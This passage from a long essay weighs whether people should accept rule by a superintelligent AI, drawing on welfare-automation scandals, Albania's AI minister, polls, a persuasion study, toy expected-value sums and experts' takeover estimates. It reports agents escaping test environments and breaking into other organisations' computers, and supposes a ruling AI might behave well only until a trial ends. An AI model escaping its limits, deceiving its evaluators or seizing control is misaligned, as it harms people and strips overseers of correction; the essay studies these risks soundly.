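A superintelligence would be very unlikely to make the averaging mistake. But if it were ordered to recover as much money as possible, it might do something worse, such as working out which people were too ill or frightened to appeal. A program that treats like cases alike will also repeat a mistake in every one of them, and automation greatly increased the number of cases. Australian officials had investigated about 20,000 a year, and the new system started about that many every week.

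Outsiders stopped both schemes. Australians took the government to court, and the Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament had pursued the matter for years. Under machine rule, citizens would need an equivalent way to make the ruler stop.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving a machine a title. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister and said that decisions on public contracts would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella" (IntelliNews, *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*). Legally, however, a decree of 19 September made Rama himself responsible for the virtual ministry, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics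 for a decade*.

Nearly a year later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described helping to evaluate bids as something Diella would do eventually. Meanwhile, prosecutors accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging contracts for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony at the end of Diella's first year in office.

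Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, told DW that she had signed a one-year contract for a chatbot and that nobody had mentioned a ministry. She is suing for €1 million. Τα Νέα reported in March that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella but agreed to hear Bisha's case. Rama was still defending the project at the United Nations on 25 September. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he presented it there as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable.

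There is no sign that Diella has awarded any contracts, so we can't judge from it whether a machine would award them fairly. Diella does illustrate a gap in the argument about bribes, because a program has no use for money but the people who write its criteria, maintain it or enter the bids do. An incorruptible system would have to resist its own operators, and people would then have to trust the system itself. As Egan reported, several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, so it isn't yet safe to assume that an AI system will stay within the powers people give it.

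### Would people vote for it?

If a majority freely chose machine rule, that would seem to answer Estlund's question, because the voters would have made the machine boss. Surveys give some idea of how likely such a choice is.

In an older survey by Spain's IE University, 66% of Spaniards, 59% of Italians and 56% of Estonians liked the idea of replacing some members of parliament with algorithms, while 69% of Britons opposed it, according to Proto Thema. A philosopher at the same university writes in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) that Chinese respondents were even more supportive.

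In late 2025, Rasmussen Reports found that 41% of likely American voters under 40 would support giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy, with 49% against. The question, which The Washington Times (2025) printed in full, began "If AI continues to improve", so respondents were judging an imaginary system that was better than today's. The question included no way of taking the power back. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group that co-sponsored the poll, read the result as a sign that young people think the present system is failing them.

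In a July 2026 YouGov poll, 52% of Americans said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 51% said it was better than Joe Biden, but only 33% said it was better than the average person. These answers suggest a low opinion of politicians more than a high opinion of machines. In an earlier round of the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, which it describes in *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% of respondents trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives.

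People can trust a chatbot more than a politician without wanting it to rule. In the Collective Intelligence Project's latest round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. Yet only 3.7% wanted an AI to settle community decisions for them, and 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. A common reason was that the people affected should decide. So a large share of ordinary respondents drew Estlund's distinction for themselves. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, and about half preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues while they made the decision.

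Two thirds of the survey's respondents were under 35, all had internet access, and the organisers don't claim that it represents any country. But other research points the same way. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* found that people in Britain and Japan accept members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resist letting it make decisions. A German experiment from 2020, reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that people consider fully automated government decisions illegitimate and think better of AI that supports human officials. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times covered, 64% of Americans also said AI was developing too fast.

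### Consent after a conversation with the candidate

Machines might themselves change opinions like these. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

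The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, including a chance to study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters still finished about 4 points behind. They matched the AI only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

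AI could also persuade people to donate money. In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p, and AI increased it by 21p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Participants were volunteers talking to strangers in a paid study, whereas a busy voter might close the window after one message.

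Influence that fades can still decide a referendum, because the vote takes place on a single day. The fading also matters less if people talk to the AI again every evening. In a normal campaign, each side could use its own AI, and much of the effect might cancel out, though Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies behind the systems could choose which positions to argue for. A vote on machine rule could be more lopsided, because the AI seeking to rule might also be the most persuasive campaigner.

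Some rules would make consent more believable. A country could limit AI campaigners to human speed and length, a limit that has removed their advantage over coached debaters. It could also try machine rule in one area of policy for five years, keep the old institutions staffed and ready to take over again, and then hold another vote. Even so, a majority can consent only for itself. Mill argued that a person can't use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that made the choice his. Voters who handed over power for good would also be giving up the freedom of people who voted against it and of people not yet born.

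In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that people agree to a government by continuing to live under it. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Children born under machine rule would be in much the same position unless they could vote to end it. Even that vote would be hard to interpret if the ruler had taught them to read and talked to them every day since.

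## Combining the comparisons into one judgement

Anyone voting on machine rule would have to weigh all these comparisons together. For each case, the table lists what caused the outcome, whether that cause would still operate if machines ruled, and which form of rule we can learn most about from it. The table omits aliens because humans have never met any, so there is no outcome to list.

| Comparison | What caused the outcome | Would the cause hold under machine rule? | Form of rule it informs |
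|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Rivals, courts, staff and customers restrained them | Only if several systems stay about equal and people still have money to spend | Many competing systems |
| Conquerors | They wanted land and gold, and treated people better where they needed their help | The wish for land or energy might, but the need for help probably wouldn't last | One indifferent ruler |
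| Company and colonial rule | People could or couldn't refuse to work and leave | Hardly, since a strike is no threat to a ruler whose machines do the work | Machines serving a few humans |
| Oil states | Rulers had an income without their subjects' work, though some feared revolt | The income would, and the fear would probably weaken | Machines serving a few humans |
| Livestock and wild animals | People wanted their bodies or their land | Not for bodies, but quite possibly for land | One indifferent ruler |
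| Pets | Owners enjoyed their company | Only if developers can build machines that do | One kindly ruler |
| Babies | Mothers cared about them | Only if developers can build that too | One kindly ruler |
| Able human rulers | They had ability, and sometimes other people could correct them | The ability would, but the correction is doubtful | One kindly ruler, or machines that only advise |

Most of these cases help us judge how people would live under a particular form of rule, but they help much less in predicting which form people would get. Pet dogs show what it is like to belong to someone who is fond of you, but they are no evidence that an AI system will be fond of anybody. To predict the form of rule, we need evidence about how AI systems behave and who controls them. So anyone combining the comparisons needs to score life under each form of rule and separately estimate how probable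 each form is.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a judge uses a scale on which her baseline, the world median today, is 50. She gives life under a kind ruler 80, life under an indifferent one 5, and life under machines that serve a few humans 40. If one of these three is coming, she thinks the probabilities are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. All of these numbers are invented, and she has left out competing systems and machines that only advise to keep the sum short. The average is:

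0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 45.5

So she expects people to live slightly worse than now. Then she reads something encouraging about AI training, and moves ten percentage points from the indifferent ruler to the kind one:

0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 53

She now expects people to live better than they do today. A change of just six points would have brought her to 50 percent. Nobody knows these probabilities to within six points, so her verdict is much less certain than the decimals make it seem.

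The scores are just as uncertain. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil incomes and treated their people very differently, so machines serving a few humans might deserve a 60 or a 20 instead of a 40. With the original probabilities, a 60 raises the average to 51.5 and a 20 lowers it to 39.5. A citizen of a rich democracy would score the kind ruler lower, because he has more to lose. If he gives that ruler a 55 and keeps the other scores, he breaks even only when the kind ruler's probability reaches 69% and the indifferent ruler's falls to 1%.

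The calculation is still useful for finding which question matters most. In the judge's version, moving one percentage point from the indifferent ruler to the kind one adds 0.75 to the average, while moving one from machines serving a few humans to the kind ruler adds only 0.4. So she would learn more from evidence about whether a ruling machine would care about people than from evidence about whether a few humans would control it.

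### Counting one cause three times

A judge may also use comparisons to adjust her probabilities, but she can easily adjust them too far. Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 1 that people would live badly. She then decides that three comparisons each double those odds: Equatorial Guinea, the Aboriginal Australians, and wild animals on land that people wanted to farm. If the three were independent evidence, she could multiply, and the odds would rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

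But in all three cases a powerful party had little use for a weaker one. If that is all she can learn from them about machines, she already learned it from Equatorial Guinea, and the other two cases add nothing. Her odds should then stay at 2 to 1, or 67%. The cases probably overlap without being identical, so the right answer may lie in between. For example, if the second and third cases each raise the odds by a quarter, she ends up at about 3 to 1.

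Hopeful people can make the same mistake by counting pets, babies and Qatari citizens as separate evidence, when all three do well because someone powerful regards them as his own. If each comparison halves the odds of a bad outcome, counting the three separately lowers its probability from 50% to 11%, while counting them as one lowers it only to 33%.

A judge can check for this by imagining that a certain cause will be absent under machine rule, then counting how many of her comparisons she would have to drop. The comparisons with companies, conquerors, colonial rule and oil states all depend at least partly on whether the powerful need the people under them. The comparisons with pets and babies depend on whether the powerful care about them. These are also the two reasons to spend money on people in the spending model. With a third cause, whether anyone can correct the ruler, the eight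 rows of the table contain perhaps three separate pieces of evidence.

Agreement among forecasters can mislead in the same way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question about human extinction or similar disempowerment. The 10% in its title matches the median answer from AI researchers in a recent survey. But the models learned from much of the same writing, some of it by those researchers, so their answers are far from independent.

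### What an average hides

A country that spends ten years at 5 on the judge's scale and the next ninety back at 50 averages 45.5 over the century. Her original gamble, in which people have a 30% chance of getting the indifferent ruler, has the same average. By this measure the two are equally good, even though the country recovers and people under an indifferent superintelligence might never be able to remove it.

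Being able to go back improves people's prospects a lot. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that people could try out their ruler, learn which of the three it was, and return to the present arrangement without losing anything. They would keep the kind ruler and dismiss the other two, so they would have a 40% chance of 80 and a 60% chance of 50. The average is 62, compared with 45.5 if they have to keep whatever they get, even though the machines are no more likely to be kind.

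A real trial would be worth less than that, because a system good at planning might behave well until the trial was over, and people might then be unable to dismiss it. Waiting also does irreversible harm. A wiser decision in 2040 would not help a child who dies this year of a disease that a competent government would have prevented. Someone at the world median or below could reasonably give that harm more weight than a Norwegian would. But a permanent mistake could affect everyone who lives afterwards, whereas a delay harms the people who die during it.

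### Judges who don't go by the average

Some people would give priority to the worst outcome. The strictest version of this view, maximin, ranks choices only by the worst thing that could happen. A maximin judge compares the 5 with 50 and refuses machine rule even if the chance of an indifferent ruler is one in a million. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who followed this rule would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. A future without superintelligence could also turn out terribly, for example through nuclear war. If the judge scores such an outcome at 5 or below, she no longer has a maximin reason to refuse machine rule.

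The philosopher Lara Buchak gave a more moderate account of caution in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her cautious judge starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, but gives it less weight than its probability. One simple way to do this is to square the probability, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%. In the original example, the judge starts at 5. She has a 70% chance of reaching at least 40 and a 40% chance of reaching 80, so her total is:

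5 + 0.49 × 35 + 0.16 × 40 = 28.55

After the encouraging news the total is 37.4, still well below 50. If the probability of machines serving a few humans stays at 30%, she would accept the gamble only once the probability of the kind ruler reached 62% and that of the indifferent one fell to 8%. So a person who goes by averages and a cautious person can agree about every fact and score and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

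A judge who gives priority to freedom hardly needs the probabilities. Suppose she thinks that being at a ruler's mercy lowers the score for life under a kind ruler by 35 points, to 45. Then none of the three outcomes, and no mixture of them, is better than the present. She would have to look to the two forms missing from the example, and would accept machines that only advise or competing systems that people could really control. Her refusal to be ruled by machines is easiest to defend where people now have some freedom.

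### What the experts' numbers measure

Several experts have published probabilities, but these are for different events, over different periods and under different conditions, so readers cannot simply use them in place of their own estimates.

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible. In September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano now thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

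He also gave a much higher figure that month, in lectures published in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the real chance is much lower. Quoting the coin flip without its condition misstates his forecast.

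Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that one person could no more stop them than stop the US military. This covers kind rulers as well as indifferent ones, but not machines that faithfully serve a few humans. His number is therefore the chance that machines come to rule, and the judge would still need to work out how people would live under them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He would call a takeover terrible even if nobody died, because it would end human self-determination, so he gives considerable weight to people having a say.

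His earlier answers show how much the choice of event matters. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that a takeover would kill most people at 11%. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

Hinton's range of 10 to 20% is for extinction. Egan reports it as the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity, while La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) says he gave it in December 2024 for a period of thirty years. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly three times the yearly risk of 10%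 over thirty years, which is about 0.35%. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes Hinton's range as the chance of societal collapse, which many people might survive.

Other researchers' figures are no easier to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving puts it at about 50% but gives no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because their periods and conditions differ.

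### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys at least put the same question to many people. The research group AI Impacts has run one since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers answered in December 2024, and their median estimate of the chance of the worst outcomes was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

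*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question's 2023 wording, which covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question therefore combines a future in which everybody is dead with one in which everybody is alive but powerless, and these are very different outcomes for someone who wants to know how ordinary people would live. It also gives no date.

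*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Another question in that round, closer to what a judge needs, asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes of superhuman AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. So most researchers had something like the judge's spread of outcomes in mind. They were rating the effect on humanity as a whole, though, so an outcome that enriched a few and left the median person slightly worse off might still have counted as good.

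All of these answers call for caution. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The same researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, although the two events sound almost identical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

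Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the risk, and their version of the question described AI development as unimpeded.

A lower threshold for disaster also produces much more agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. But a catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A bad computer virus could cost $100 billion and leave nearly everyone's life much as before.

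### Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, thinks people should stop publishing such figures. Scribner reports that he said in September that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. He thinks these predictions do harm, for example by scaring young people out of going to college, and he called the forecasters' track record horrible. Hinton did say in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within about five years. Hospitals still need radiologists.

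Huang is right that little supports the numbers. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, we can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days when she said so. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way. Christiano agrees that there is no quantitative model or reference class to turn to, and calls any figure an expression of somebody's subjective opinion. Hinton has described estimates like his own as a wild guess.

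But Huang has given a figure too. He told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. He has no past superintelligences to base that on either, and zero is a much bolder claim than 10% because it leaves no room for being wrong. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports Hinton's reply that nobody can calculate this risk accurately, and that Nvidia profits from rapid AI development. Huang's commercial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

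A subjective probability can still be useful if it conveys how worried someone is more precisely than "serious" or "unlikely" would. Hinton defended his own figure in roughly this way in a Guardian interview reported by the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika. He said he meant that the risk is serious, not that he was predicting a particular event. He added that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that people won't get a second try if AI takes control.

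Whether to board depends on more than the 10% risk. Suppose the judge sees a 10% chance of extinction, which she scores at 5, and a 90% chance of a kind ruler, which she scores at 80. The average is 72.5, so if she goes by averages she should get on. Hinton's passenger stays off because he gives the crash more weight than an average does, and probably because he can wait for a safer bus. The judge might also stay off if she thought 5 was far too high a score for extinction. She would have to score it at −220 to bring the average down to 50, and she might do that if she counted everyone who would otherwise have been born.
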